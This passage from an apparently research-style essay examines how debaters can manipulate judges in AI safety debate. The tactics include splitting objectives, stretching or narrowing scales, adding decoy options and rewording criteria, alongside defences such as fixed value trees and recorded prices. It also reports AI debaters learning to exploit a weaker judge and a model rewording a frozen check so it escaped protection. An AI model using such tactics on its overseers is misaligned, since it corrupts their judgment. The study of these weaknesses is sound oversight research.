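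Both reactions make sense as guesses about what the guest wants. They also suggest that an AI judge in the flood debate would need to know whose trade-offs to apply. If nobody tells it the town's price for a hectare, it has to infer one from the prompt and from a debate that the debaters mostly write.

### Do AI judges adjust for ranges?

There is even less evidence about ranges. *Change the Number, Change the Answer* (2026) examines how AI models' scores for texts differ between rating scales with 3, 5, 11 or 21 points. This varies the range of marks the judge can award, not the range of outcomes those marks stand for.

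Reusens and colleagues also gave the hotel prices in US dollars, which made the numbers about eight times smaller. The implied trade-offs stayed broadly similar, with a few exceptions. This is mildly reassuring because it suggests the models weren't just reacting to the size of the numbers. But the real range of prices hadn't changed. Neither experiment shows whether an AI judge would correct its weights if someone stretched the range of outcomes.

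### People judging manipulated debates

The people who overweighted split objectives in the weighting experiments weren't judging debates. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) tested whether other kinds of manipulation can sway people who read an AI debate.

They built their debates from four detective stories with known solutions. One AI debater accused the real culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect. Each had three turns, and neither could invent facts. The researchers then had an AI model rewrite one side's arguments using one of four tactics:

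- anchoring the judge on information that came up early
- using logical fallacies
- adding technical or legal jargon
- making the argument longer, with an extra supporting reason

The side accusing the culprit used the tactic in some debates and the other side used it in the rest, so the researchers could separate the effect of the tactic from the advantage of being right. There were 68 debates in total, with two versions of each manipulated debate and one ordinary debate per story.

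Each of the 369 participants judged one debate and earned a bonus for naming the culprit. Across all four tactics, manipulation shifted verdicts by 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used it (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). Estimates for the individual tactics ranged from 7.1 points for fallacies to 11.1 for length, but none was statistically significant, and too few people saw each tactic to tell whether any particular one worked.

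The researchers also filtered the manipulated debates before the study. Six AI models judged each debate, and the researchers kept it only if the manipulation moved at least one model in the intended direction and none the other way. They regenerated the debates that failed. A typical attempt at manipulation might therefore have less effect than 8.6 points. But training a debater on a judge's verdicts applies a similar filter, because it reinforces whatever wins.

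The design also favoured the manipulator because the opponent never responded to the tactic. The researchers rewrote one side's arguments but left the other side's turns as they were in the ordinary debate. In a live debate, the opponent could point out the fallacy or explain the jargon, so the study provides little evidence about how well an alert opponent protects the judge.

The 88 participants who correctly identified the manipulated side chose it 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else. Spotting the tactic may have helped them resist it. But they answered the question about bias after giving their verdict, and people who have just rejected an argument may be quicker to call it biased.

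Speaking order seemed to matter even more than manipulation. Participants found the culprit 63% of the time when the truthful side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. But each story always used the same order, so differences between the stories may explain some of this gap. Carro and colleagues, by contrast, had their debaters speak simultaneously because of earlier evidence that judges favoured the second speaker. If order also matters in debates about trade-offs, the success of a split could depend on whether the debater using it lists the objectives first.

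It is uncertain how much of this carries over to the flood debate. Adding length is the tactic most like splitting, because it gives one side an extra item, but here the extra item is a fourth reason to suspect the gardener rather than a fourth objective. Anchoring in this study meant a pull towards early information, whereas the anchoring formula describes a pull towards equal weights. Every story also had one correct solution, so participants were working out what had happened rather than deciding how much they cared about different outcomes.

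### Would AI debaters make these moves?

Ordinary instructions can lead a debater to argue about what should count. *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* (2025) prompts AI debaters to compare competing impacts and, in the closing speech, to frame how the debate should be evaluated. It also tells them that the judge will ignore rhetoric and presentation. A judge prompt in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* similarly instructs the judge to ignore persuasive language. Splitting could still sway a judge who ignores these things, because a list of sub-objectives looks like part of the argument.

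AI debates tend to draw on a wide range of values. In *Value-Rich, Differently Organized*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) compared a human debate on each of 60 topics from Chinese debating competitions with debates that five AI systems generated on the same topic. They classified the arguments using ten broad values from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, such as security, tradition and achievement. The human debates drew on an average of 4.9 of these values, while the AI systems averaged between 5.4 and 5.6.

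The difference was clearest within individual speeches, where the AI systems spread their appeals more evenly over different values. It was smaller over whole debates, and wasn't statistically significant there for GPT-5.4. Li and colleagues also asked 120 members of university debating teams to compare pairs of debates without knowing who had written them. When one debate in the pair was human-written, they picked it as more focused on its central values 74% of the time.

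This is evidence that the speakers drew on many values, but not that they added objectives strategically. A strategic debater would divide the objectives that favour its own side and leave the others whole. Li and colleagues didn't measure whether the extra values favoured the speaker or persuaded any judge. They call their measures descriptive and note that a wide spread of values may simply reflect an argument that considers several perspectives.

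Their measure could also fail to detect splitting. If Plan B's debater replaced "wetland" with birds, fish and water quality, the judge would see two more items, but the number of values would stay the same because all three would probably fall under universalism, the value that includes environmental welfare. Conversely, a debater who mentioned safety, tradition and freedom once each would score high on breadth without splitting anything.

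Strategic splitting more plausibly comes from training than from this general breadth. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues told their debaters which tactics to use, so their study doesn't show whether debaters would discover such tactics themselves. Carro and colleagues cite an experiment in which training debaters with a weaker AI judge improved accuracy on mathematical problems, which had right answers, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge. If debaters trained on questions like the flood plans with a judge that counted criteria, splitting would be an easy exploit to learn.

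## Does it help to fix the objectives before the debate begins?

A debater can split an objective only while the list of objectives is still open. If the judge decides which objectives count before the debate begins, Plan B's debater can still talk about birds, fish and water quality, but can't turn them into three new objectives. How much this protects the verdict depends on what the judge fixes in advance.

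### The list, the weights or the parent's share

Under the loosest commitment, the judge fixes only the list of objectives before the debate (cost, serious injuries and wetland lost) and sets the weights afterward. At $k = 0.3$, cost gets a weight of 0.512 and Plan A wins, as it did before anyone split an objective. But the judge has heard every speech before setting the weights, and a long passage about young fish may have raised the wetland's weight for good or bad reasons.

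A stricter commitment also covers the top-level weights. The judge states the weights (0.512, 0.182 and 0.306) and fixes the ranges before the first speech, so the debaters can dispute only how the plans perform. They then gain nothing by splitting objectives, but they also can't change the weights with true and relevant arguments about why an objective matters.

A parent-weight cap lets the debaters divide an objective during the debate, on condition that the parts share the weight the whole already had. Suppose the wetland has 0.306 and Plan B's debater divides it into $m$ parts. The judge's pull towards equal weights may well operate again inside the branch, so a part with a true share $s_j$ of the wetland's value gets

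$$w_j = 0.306 \times \left(0.7\,s_j + \frac{0.3}{m}\right)$$

The true shares add up to 1, and so do $m$ shares of $1/m$. The parts therefore add up to 0.306 × (0.7 + 0.3) = 0.306 for any $m$, and nothing is taken from cost.

| Parts of the wetland | Cost on a flat list | Winner | Cost with the cap | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.512 | A | 0.512 | A |
| 3 | 0.472 | B | 0.512 | A |
| 12 | 0.433 | B | 0.512 | A |

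The cap turns the two-stage weighting that most analysts already use into a rule. It doesn't require estimating $k$ or proving that a debater meant to mislead.

Fixing the objectives beforehand doesn't correct the weights the judge started with. A judge pulled more strongly towards equal weights would pick Plan B on the original list, and the cap would preserve the mistake. The cap also wouldn't help if the tree listed birds, fish and water quality as main objectives from the start, because the weight on cost would begin at 0.472 and stay there.

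### Ways around the cap

Plan B's debater could argue that fishing is a local industry rather than part of the wetland, so it belongs at the top level, next to cost and safety. If the judge hasn't set weights yet, adding this fourth objective lowers the weight of cost to 0.487, which is enough for Plan B to win. If the weights are already fixed and the others shrink in proportion to make room, Plan B wins once fishing gets more than about 2.3% of the total.

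A rule could require the weight given to fishing to come out of the wetland's weight, but only if the wetland's weight already covered fish. Someone has to decide whether it did, and the two debaters will disagree.

A less obvious way around the cap is to split the objective that favours the other side. Suppose Plan A costs 30 million euros to build and 10 million to maintain, while Plan B costs 55 million to build and 5 million to maintain. The totals are still 40 and 60 million. Plan B's debater proposes to score construction and maintenance separately, each from the worse plan to the better one. Even a judge who states the true weights, and divides the 0.588 for cost correctly between the two parts, now gets the wrong answer:

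- Plan A is better on construction, which has 25/30 of the cost weight, and scores 0.490.
- Plan B gets the other 5/30 of the cost weight plus everything for injuries and wetland, and scores 0.510.

This happens because the original weight of 0.588 was for a swing of 20 million euros, while the swings in the two parts add up to 30 million. The cost branch should now weigh 30/44, or 0.682, but the cap prevents that correction. The loophole exists whenever the plans rank differently on different parts of a branch. For cost, the judge can easily close it by adding up the parts in euros and then scoring the total on the original scale. Birds and water quality have no common unit, so the judge would have to score the wetland as a whole and use the parts only to explain that score.

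Wording is harder to control. "Wetland lost" and "irreplaceable habitat destroyed" could describe the same 50 hectares. *Rubrics Carry the Standard* (Asgari, Ying and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment by Ding and colleagues on rubrics, the written criteria that AI judges use for grading. Edits that kept the criteria the same and passed the usual checks still shifted a judge's preferences by up to 27.9% in the areas they targeted. A commitment should therefore fix the exact words of each objective as well as its place in the tree.

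### Equal shares can still change the score

The cap also doesn't control how the parts combine. Morton's house buyer wanted a place to exercise, and either a park or a pool would do. If that objective has a weight of 0.3, a house with only a park earns all of it. If the objective is split into "park" and "pool" at 0.15 each, the same house earns half, while a rival house with both still earns 0.3. The rival now leads by 0.15 on this objective, even though the parent's weight hasn't changed.

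*Are We Grading Properly?* measured this effect in medical benchmarks. Its main test used HealthBench Professional, which has 525 conversations and 1,135 criteria written by physicians. Some criteria award their points if an answer does "at least one of the following" things, and others only if it does "all of the following". The researchers split each such criterion, worth $P$ points and listing $N$ things, into $N$ criteria worth $P/N$ points each. The same AI grader then marked the same answers again.

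Splitting the "at least one" criteria lowered scores in the affected conversations by 8.2 to 15.9 points out of 100, depending on which models answered and graded. Splitting the "all" criteria raised them by 18.9 points. Scores over the whole benchmark shifted by at most 6 points, because many conversations contained no such criterion.

Partial credit explains why scores fell on some criteria and rose on others. An answer that does one of three acceptable things used to get full marks and now gets a third, while an answer that does two of three required things used to get nothing and now gets two thirds. If the grader had simply become stricter or more lenient the second time, scores on both kinds of criteria would have moved the same way. Among the 219 "at least one" criteria that the researchers could split automatically, 52 had an answer that did exactly one of the listed things.

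The effect is reversed for criteria that deduct points. In MentalHealthBench, just over half of the "at least one" criteria were penalties, and splitting all the bundled criteria raised most models' scores by up to 1.75 points. On a third benchmark, LiveMedBench, the effects were below one point.

Six models answered the same 512 HealthBench conversations, and the splits did not change their ranking under either of two graders. This is less reassuring for debate, because the researchers split every bundled criterion by a mechanical rule and averaged over hundreds of conversations, so much of the effect fell on all six models alike. A debater would pick the one split that hurts the opponent in a single decision. With the judge's stated weights, Plan A leads Plan B by only 2.4 points out of 100.

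The researchers also point out that a changed score doesn't show the original criterion was wrong, since "at least one of" may be what the physician meant. A parent-weight cap therefore needs a second condition, that the parts combine the same way they did in the parent criterion.

### A debate system that picks its criteria first

*Efficient LLM Safety Evaluation through Multi-Agent Debate* (Lin, Shen and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that fixes the judging criteria before the debate begins. The system uses debate to decide whether a chatbot has given a harmful answer to someone trying to get around its safeguards. For each case, an AI model first selects the five most relevant aspects of safety. A critic then argues that the answer is harmful, a defender disputes this, and a judge decides, all using the same five aspects. These shared aspects were meant to stop small models from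 drifting off topic in long exchanges.

Lin and colleagues compared the verdicts with human labels on a benchmark of 11,100 answers. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for agreement no better than chance and 1 for perfect agreement. The full system, with three rounds of debate, reached 0.733, compared with 0.724 without the step that selects the aspects. Adding a fourth round to the full system made nearly as much difference, lowering agreement to 0.726. Skipping the debate lowered agreement far more, to 0.571.

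Selecting aspects in advance did little to improve accuracy but caused no visible harm. The test can't show whether it protects against manipulation, because neither debater was trying to add or divide aspects, and the aspects had no weights that dividing them could distort. A fairer test would train the debaters to win, then compare a fixed list of aspects with one they could change.

### Commitment in hiring

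Outside AI, the experiment closest to this defence comes from research on discrimination. In *Constructed Criteria*, Uhlmann and Cohen (2005) had participants choose between male and female applicants for jobs that people associate with one gender. Participants changed their minds about what the job required to match whatever credentials the applicant of the preferred gender had, rather than seeing the men and women as having different strengths. For a police chief, for example, they might change their minds about whether toughness or communication skills matter more. When participants committed to their criteria before learning the applicant's gender, the discrimination disappeared.

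The first part of this result has not held up well. In *Creative destruction in science*, Tierney, Hardy and colleagues (2020) repeated key materials from the first of the 2005 studies, combined with materials from a follow-up, in a much larger sample. Male evaluators favoured women overall. Participants who saw themselves as highly objective tended to shape the hiring criteria to favour one gender, but it was the opposite gender from the one favoured in the original study. The replication didn't include the commitment experiment, so the finding that matters most here still rests on the original study.

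Better support comes from a large preregistered experiment by Ebersole (2019), which Tierney and colleagues reanalysed. Participants read about studies comparing home care with day care for children. Some studies assigned children at random and others matched them statistically. Participants who hadn't committed to a standard rejected the method of whichever study contradicted their beliefs. Those who had said in advance which method was more valid showed no such effect.

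In both experiments, people adjusted the criteria to suit themselves. The flood judge may have no favourite, and the debater is the one trying to change the criteria. But the timing seems likely to matter in the same way, because participants committed to their criteria before they knew which conclusion those criteria would support. A judge who draws up the tree after reading that Plan A is cheap and Plan B is green has lost some of that protection. The judge still needs some idea of the outcomes to compare swings, so complete ignorance isn't possible.

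### Commitment in public procurement

EU law on public contracts governs competitions in which rival bidders have a large stake in how the buyer weights the criteria. In the Court of Justice case *Lianakis & Ors* (2008), the Greek municipality of Alexandroupolis had invited bids for a town-planning and land-registry project. Its notice listed three criteria in order of priority, but without weights: experience, manpower and equipment, and ability to meet the deadline.

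Thirteen firms responded before the municipality's committee set the weights at 60, 20 and 20 and decided how to score each criterion. It scored experience, for instance, by the value of completed projects, with no points for projects worth up to 500,000 euros and the full 60 for those above 12 million. The winner got 78 points and the next two bidders got 72 and 70. Those two bidders argued that the winner came first because of rules made after the bids were in. The Court held that an authority can't apply weights or sub-criteria that it hasn't already disclosed to the bidders.

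An earlier case, ATI EAC, comes close to the parent-weight cap. The authority had published its criteria, their weights and the sub-criteria. One criterion had five headings, according to isurv's case summary, *ATI EAC* (2005). The authority decided how to divide the weight among the sub-criteria only shortly before opening the bids. The Court allowed this on three conditions, which it restated in Lianakis. The later decision must not alter the published criteria, contain anything that would have changed how bidders prepared their bids, or rest on grounds likely to discriminate against one of them.

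The last condition is the hard one to apply to debate. A contracting authority can divide a criterion's weight among its parts before it opens the bids, but a debater who proposes a split already knows which plan it helps. The debater can therefore suggest the parts but shouldn't decide how much weight each one gets.

Even in procurement, the commitment has limits. Eubelius' *No general obligation to notify the evaluation method for tenders in advance* describes a 2016 judgment about a contract with published weights of 50 each for quality and price. The Court held that authorities don't, in principle, have to announce how they will evaluate and rank bids. The scoring scale can therefore still decide the result, as it did when Plan B's debater stretched the range for cost.

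These judgments show what a legal system with many competing bidders forbids, but not how often sub-criteria added late change the winner. Also, the rules protect bidders, who need to know what to offer, whereas in the flood debate, the judge needs protection.

### What people leave off the list

Fixing the objectives early assumes the judge already knows which ones belong in the tree. Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2008), in *Generating Objectives*, asked people to list their objectives for decisions that mattered to them. In three studies, participants left out nearly half of the objectives they later recognised as relevant, and they rated the missing ones almost as important as those they had thought of themselves. The researchers found the same pattern in a strategic decision at a technology firm.

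A strict commitment can therefore produce the wrong verdict. The judge who doubled the price of a hectare after hearing about the young fish should choose Plan B, which is then better by 4 million euros. If the old weights are binding, that judge must still choose Plan A.

Fixed weights cost the judge 4 million euros here, but they save 6 million when a split contains nothing new and would have tipped the verdict to Plan B. With these figures, fixed weights save money on average if more than 40% of the splits that would change the verdict contain nothing new. Nobody knows the real proportion. It is presumably higher when debaters train against the judge and lower when the judge's first list of objectives was careless.

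The judge could avoid this trade-off by keeping the cap on the parts but letting the price of the whole change. After the debate, someone asks the judge whether a hectare is still worth 0.2 million euros. A judge who has learned something about fish says 0.4 million, and Plan B wins, while one who has only heard three names for the same wetland says 0.2 million, and Plan A wins. This would separate a real argument from an empty split if judges can answer the question reliably. The hotel experiment gives some reason to doubt that they can, at least for AI judges, who set higher prices when the description was more glowing.

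People also work out their standards by applying them. Asgari and colleagues mention earlier research on a tool called EvalGen, in which users' criteria shifted as they graded more examples. If the flood judge compared a few invented plans before the debate, some of these changes might happen then instead of while a debater is talking.

A written list can also narrow what a judge looks for. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that their five aspects may make it harder to detect a new kind of harm that falls outside them. Asgari and colleagues saw something similar in a checklist for grading security reports. One open-ended item was whether the report mentioned every other real weakness in the system. An AI model revising the checklist replaced it with a list of expected weaknesses. Before the change, the checklist caught every report that left out a problem nobody had planned for, but after four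 rounds of revision it caught a quarter of such reports.

A value tree could also have an open item, such as "any other important consequence", but if that item carries weight, debaters can use it to add new objectives. At $k = 0.3$, a fourth item that favours Plan B is enough to defeat Plan A. It would be safer to ask about other important consequences before the judge sets any weights, and to leave the open item out of the scoring.

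### Who should write the tree?

If nobody can change the tree during the debate, much of the debaters' influence passes to whoever writes it. The judge is the obvious author because the preferences are the judge's own. But a judge working alone is likely to miss a large share of what matters, a problem that Bond and colleagues measured.

A third party with no stake in the outcome, such as an analyst, can prompt the judge for missing objectives and notice when two items overlap. But outsiders also add their own structure. A judgment published by Judiciary NI describes how the assessors of one public contract wrote guidance sheets after firms had submitted their bids but before anyone opened them. The sheets divided the published questions into 39 topics and 186 items. Assessors who do this may give more space to the topics they know best, even if they don't intend to favour anyone.

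AI models can write long lists quickly, and many evaluation systems now rely on them. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) surveys rubrics written by human experts, by models, and by both together. Asgari and colleagues cite research in which model-written rubrics were longer and more finely divided than human ones. In a flat list of objectives, that difference alone could shift weight towards whatever the model described in most detail.

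They found a more serious problem in their own experiments. An AI agent inspected a simulated cloud system and reported its security weaknesses, and an AI judge graded the report with yes-or-no checks. A report passed only if every answer was yes. With six checks written by a person, 96% of the correct reports passed. With twelve checks written by Claude Opus, 4% passed, because many of the checks required things that weren't part of the task, such as advice on how to fix the weakness. Changing the judge model made a difference of only a few points.

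Asking a model to review the checks made them worse. After four rounds of review by Opus, the share of correct reports that passed the human-written checklist fell from 97% to 6% in one run and 11% in another. Having the model write sample reports to test its own checklist didn't help either, because it wrote them to the same mistaken standard. The judge's verdicts agreed with the model's on at least 71 of the 72 samples, but the checklist still failed 94% of the correct reports.

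Information from outside the model did help. After Opus received 36 reports with the correct verdicts, its revised checklist passed more than 80% of the correct reports and still caught the flawed ones. For a value tree, the equivalent would be a set of choices the judge has already made between invented flood plans. A tree that can't reproduce those choices doesn't describe the judge's preferences.

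Asgari and colleagues then tried to protect a good checklist against later revisions. They froze the checks that came from people or from labelled examples. They scored each remaining check by dividing the credit for each flawed report equally among the checks that caught it, and the blame for each wrongly failed report equally among the checks that failed it. A revision could not delete a check that was the only one to catch some flaw, or add a check that failed a correct report. Together, these rules kept nine of ten revised checklists within five points of their starting quality.

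The exception arose because a model had rewritten a frozen check so heavily that the software no longer recognised it and accepted it as new. It shows how hard it is to keep an item fixed when someone may reword it. A debater who renames part of the wetland "the local fishing industry" is likewise relying on the judge to count it as a new objective. These checklists had no weights, however, so the experiments concern what goes on a list and don't test splitting bias.

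The evidence favours sharing the work of writing the objectives, although nobody has tested this in a debate. A model or an analyst could suggest objectives, and the judge could strike out irrelevant ones, group those that overlap and weight the groups. Striking out objectives is the safer kind of change. When Asgari and colleagues allowed models only to delete or merge checks, the security checklists kept their quality, though one set of checks for judging summaries became somewhat stricter.

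Whoever writes the tree should also work from the question alone, before seeing either debater's answer. Otherwise Plan B's debater can answer "Plan B protects birds, fish and clean water", and the tree may already have three wetland branches when the debate begins.

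## Does stating the range of outcomes protect the weights?

Even with a fixed list of objectives, Plan B's debater can ask the judge to score cost from 0 to 100 million euros instead of 40 to 60 million. One defence is to state the range next to each objective before the judge weights it.

The question "how important is cost?" has no definite answer unless it comes with a range of costs. At the flood judge's prices for injuries and wetland, the correct weight of cost is 0.588 if the scale covers 20 million euros, 0.877 if it covers 100 million and 0.935 if it covers 200 million.

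People answer the question anyway, perhaps because they already have a range in mind. Monat hypothesizes that someone who calls a car's performance twice as important as its style is picturing the best and worst cars they know. When 42 people rated the food at two restaurants from 0 to 10, 88% said they had compared the two with other restaurants they knew. If the hypothesis is right, a judge can give an importance weight that is sensible for the range they have in mind but wrong for the scale a debater has proposed.

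### Three ways to ask for a weight

In a direct rating, the judge gives each objective points for importance, and the range of outcomes may be printed beside it. In swing weighting, as in the fairy godmother's offer, the judge compares improvements that each take one objective from its worst outcome to its best.

In a trade-off question, the judge adjusts one of two imaginary plans until both are equally good. Suppose the first plan costs 60 million euros, leads to 12 serious injuries and destroys no wetland, while the second leads to the same number of injuries but destroys 50 hectares. The flood judge says the second plan would have to cost 50 million to match the first, because the judge values the wetland at 10 million. That is halfway along the cost scale from 60 to 40 million, so wetland gets half the weight of cost. A similar question about injuries gives 56 million, which is a fifth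 of the way along, so injuries get a fifth of the weight of cost. The weights are again 0.588 for cost, 0.294 for wetland and 0.118 for injuries.

Stating the range isn't enough. Fischer's *Range Sensitivity of Attribute Weights in Multiattribute Value Models* found that people ignore the range when they rate importance directly. Baron (2000), in *Measuring value tradeoffs*, describes a task behind this finding, in which people weighted the salary and holidays of a job. The salary ran from 25,000 to 35,000 dollars, and the holidays ran from either 10 to 20 days or 5 to 25. The question stated these ranges, yet people gave holidays no more weight when the range doubled. Two other methods, swing weighting and trade-off questions, did better.

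Fischer's explanation is that weights respond to the range when the task makes people compare amounts of one thing with amounts of another. A judge has to think about euros and hectares to answer the trade-off question, but can ignore a range printed next to the word "cost".

### How much of the adjustment do people make?

Von Nitzsch and Weber's range sensitivity index measures how far people adjust a weight when its range changes. It uses the ratio $o = w/(1-w)$, which compares an objective's weight with the combined weight of all the others:

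$$\text{RSI} = \frac{o_{\text{stated}} - o_{\text{old}}}{o_{\text{correct}} - o_{\text{old}}}$$

An index of 1 means full adjustment, and 0 means the person kept the old weight. Plan A wins only if the judge treats the stretched cost scale as worth more than 70 million euros, an index above 0.625.

Monat lists Fischer's results for each way of asking. Applied to the flood plans, they give:

| Question | Index | Implied worth of the 100-million cost scale (€m) | Winner |
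|---|---|---|---|
| Direct importance | 0.12 | 29.6 | B |
| Swing weighting | 0.62 | 69.6 | B, barely |
| Trade-off | 0.63 to 0.78 | 70.4 to 82.4 | A |

The near miss for swing weighting comes from the particular flood figures, and a clearer decision would still come out right. But Monat's example of the three cars comes out wrong at the same index of 0.62. The weight of price should fall from 0.7 to 0.18 but only falls to about 0.51, so the cheapest car still wins by 5.07 to 4.94. An index of 0.62 is also fairly high for this research. The average was 0.34 in both von Nitzsch and Weber's results and a later study by Gedenk and Sattler.

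Monat concluded that people shouldn't have to adjust their weights. In his proposed method, they name an excellent and a terrible price from their own experience, score every option on that scale and use ordinary importance weights.

Monat's experiments compared this method with swing weighting on a scale that covered only the range of the options. In the first, 42 graduate students and university staff used both methods to evaluate three cars priced at $22,900, $23,000 and $23,100. The most expensive car was clearly the best on everything else. The cheapest was slightly worse than the middle one on fuel economy and style, and equal on performance. He then ran similar experiments with plasma televisions and electric guitars.

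Almost everyone ranked the best option first with either method. The methods differed on the other two options. Monat expected people to prefer the one that was slightly more expensive but better overall. With the personal scales, 100% did so for cars, 100% for televisions and 98% for guitars. With swing weighting, the figures were 86%, 77% and 95%, and the difference for guitars wasn't statistically significant.

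People whose two methods disagreed about the cars seem to have gone wrong by barely lowering the weight on price to reflect its tiny range. The prices differed by only 200 dollars, but this group's median swing weight for price was 0.33, compared with a median importance weight of 0.36. Among the others, the median swing weight was 0.11.

These experiments don't show that personal scales are better in general. Monat deliberately chose cases with nearly equal prices, where swing weighting was most likely to fail, and didn't measure the index. He also treated a preference for the cheapest car over the middle one as an error, though a buyer who doesn't care about style might reasonably prefer to keep the 100 dollars. No one was trying to influence the participants' scales, yet the price they called terrible still ranged from 22,000 to 60,000 dollars.

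### Local and global ranges

The Government Analysis Function calls a scale local if the options set its ends, and global if someone sets them independently of the options. If the options cost between 40 and 60 million euros, that is the local range, while 0 to 100 million is a global one. A debater can gain by controlling either range.

A debater can change a local range by adding an option. If the debater adds a 100-million-euro plan that nobody supports, the cost scale runs from 40 to 100 million euros, and Plan A's cost advantage covers only a third of that range. If the judge keeps the old weights, that advantage is worth 0.196, against 0.412 for Plan B's advantages on injuries and wetland, so Plan B wins.

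A debater can change a global range by arguing about what counts as a plausible outcome. Monat distinguishes ranges based on what people have experienced, what they can imagine, what they could realistically achieve and what the rules allow. He also mentions a range of every conceivable price, which for a dozen eggs might run from nothing to 10 trillion dollars. On that scale, the difference between any two real prices is negligible, so a debater who wants cost to matter less will argue for the broadest definition the judge will accept.

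Narrowing the scales can be just as misleading. Suppose the judge is thinking of flood schemes in general, with costs from 0 to 100 million euros, up to 20 injuries and up to 500 hectares of wetland lost. The correct weights for those ranges are 0.417 for cost, 0.167 for injuries and 0.417 for wetland. Plan B's debater then makes the reasonable suggestion of scoring only the differences between the two plans. If the judge keeps the same weights, Plan B wins by 0.583 to 0.417.

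The error comes from combining weights set for one range with scores measured on another, so neither sort of range is safe by itself. If a debater changes a scale, the judge also has to replace the weights.

### Which arguments about ranges should matter?

Some arguments about ranges are factual. Suppose Plan B's debater shows that Plan A has a one-in-four chance of running over budget and costing 72 million euros. Plan A's expected cost rises from 40 to 48 million. Plan B then costs only 12 million more and brings benefits worth 14 million, so it should win. Plan A's debater can challenge the forecast, and the debate may expose a bad one.

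It may be equally true that a town could spend 100 million euros on flood protection, but that isn't evidence of what either plan would cost. Using that figure to set the top of the scale shouldn't affect the verdict.

Sometimes, though, a judge can learn from a range what a number means. In Baron's example of exam marks, a ten-point difference may mean more if everyone scored between 20 and 50 than if scores ran from 0 to 60. Similarly, a judge who doesn't know whether 50 hectares is a lot may learn something from the size of the estuary. If only 60 hectares were left, each one might be worth more. A judge who changes their mind for this reason should be able to state a new price per hectare. If the price is still 0.2 million euros, the new scale shouldn't change anything.

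### Recording prices instead of weights

In the strongest version of this defence, the judge states unit trade-offs instead of weights, and a program calculates the weights for whatever ranges the debaters use.

Let $\Delta_i$ be Plan A's advantage on objective $i$ in its original units, with a minus sign where Plan B is better. Dividing by the width of the range, $R_i$, turns this into a difference in scores. With the weights calculated from the unit trade-offs $t_i$, the gap between the plans is

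$$V_A - V_B = \sum_i \frac{t_i R_i}{\sum_j t_j R_j}\cdot\frac{\Delta_i}{R_i} = \frac{\sum_i t_i \Delta_i}{\sum_j t_j R_j}$$

The range cancels out of the numerator, which for the flood plans is 20 − 4 − 10 = 6 million euros. It remains only in the denominator, which is always positive, so a debater who stretches a scale can make the gap look smaller but can't change the winner.

The judge may not need an exact price for a hectare. Plan B costs 20 million euros more and avoids two injuries worth 4 million, so the 50 hectares must be worth at least the other 16 million for Plan B to be worthwhile. The break-even price is 16/50 = 0.32 million euros per hectare, whatever the range. The judge can just decide whether a hectare is worth more or less than that.

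This break-even price depends on the value of avoiding an injury. It is 0.36 million euros per hectare if avoiding an injury is worth 1 million, and 0.28 million if avoiding one is worth 3 million. A judge who values a hectare at 0.2 million would choose Plan A in both cases, and would switch only if avoiding an injury were worth more than 5 million. The UK Government's *Use of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis in options appraisal of economic cases* (2024) recommends similar checks, in which analysts vary the scores and weights to see whether the top option changes.

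A break-even price also gives the debaters a relevant question to argue about. Plan B's debater can argue that young fish make a hectare worth more than 0.32 million euros, and Plan A's debater can dispute that.

### Can the judge's prices be trusted?

The price per hectare that people give often depends on the range or on how many hectares the question mentions, though in theory it shouldn't. In a study by Jones-Lee, Loomes and Philips that Baron cites, people said they would pay only about 20% more for a car safety device that reduced the risk of injury by three times as much.

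If the flood judge were equally insensitive, they might pay 10 million euros for 50 hectares and still pay 8.3 million for a third of that area. That second amount implies a price of 0.5 million euros per hectare, which would be enough for Plan B to win. The question should therefore be about all 50 hectares at stake.

That also helps when the price isn't constant. In an example from the Government Analysis Function, raising a crisis response service's capacity from 80 to 100 calls an hour is worth 50 points, but raising it from 180 to 200 is worth only about 10. Suppose the judge barely minds losing the first hectare of wetland, but the price of each further hectare rises steadily, reaching 0.4 million euros for the fiftieth. All 50 hectares together are still worth about 10 million. But if Plan B's debater gets the judge to price only the last hectare, then multiplies by 50, the wetland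 seems to be worth 20 million. In a decision with several plans, the judge would need to price several amounts of wetland.

The size of the other numbers in the question can also affect the answer. Baron asked 53 people how they would trade travel time against money when buying a CD player or a television that cost three times as much. Their answers implied that an hour was worth roughly twice as much when buying the television, presumably because the same saving looked smaller next to a higher price.

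Bushong, Rabin and Schwartzstein (2019), in *A Model of Relative Thinking*, found that ranges can have a similar effect. Everyone imagined buying a 500-dollar phone after half an hour in the shop. In the scenario, one group had expected to pay between 490 and 510 dollars and the other between 190 and 810. The first group, which had also expected a wider range of waiting times, was more willing to fill out a 15-minute survey to save 5 dollars. Mentioning a 100-million-euro scheme might therefore still make 20 million look small, even if the judge states prices rather than weights. The evidence is mixed, though, because Bondi and colleagues found the opposite effect in complicated contracts.

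Bushong and colleagues predict that people give less weight to an objective when its outcomes become more uncertain. If so, Plan B's debater could benefit from stressing that both plans might cost far more or less than expected, even if the expected gap stayed at 20 million euros. But a judge who worries about a ruinous bill has a legitimate reason to care about uncertainty, and a single weight per euro or per hectare doesn't capture that concern.

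### Anchoring in trade-off questions

Trade-off questions have a bias of their own. Sun and colleagues asked their 336 participants to consider apartments with different rents, commutes and distances to the shops. Participants answered trade-off questions that used their most important objective as the reference point and others that used their least important one. The average weights were:

| Objective | Most important as reference | Least important as reference |
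|---|---|---|
| Most important | 0.592 | 0.553 |
| Middle | 0.272 | 0.331 |
| Least important | 0.135 | 0.116 |

The researchers attribute this to people starting from the worst level of the objective they are adjusting and stopping too soon. To see whether this affected decisions, they used each person's weights to rank sets of five invented apartments. The correlation between the two rankings averaged 0.69, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Ordinary inconsistency between answers would also lower this figure, so anchoring may not explain all of the disagreement.

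Suppose the flood judge starts at 60 million euros and works down to find the price that makes up for losing the wetland. If the judge stopped at 52 million instead of 50 million, they would value the wetland at 8 million, which helps Plan A. If the judge started at 40 million and worked up, stopping at 48 million, they would value it at 12 million, which helps Plan B. Plan A would still win in both cases, because the judge would have to stop at 44 million or lower to change the verdict.

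Sun and colleagues recommend using both reference points and combining the answers. In their experiment, this gave the most important and middle objectives weights between the two extremes. They count this as a reduction in bias, but nobody knew the participants' true weights, so the experiment can't show that the combined weights were more accurate.

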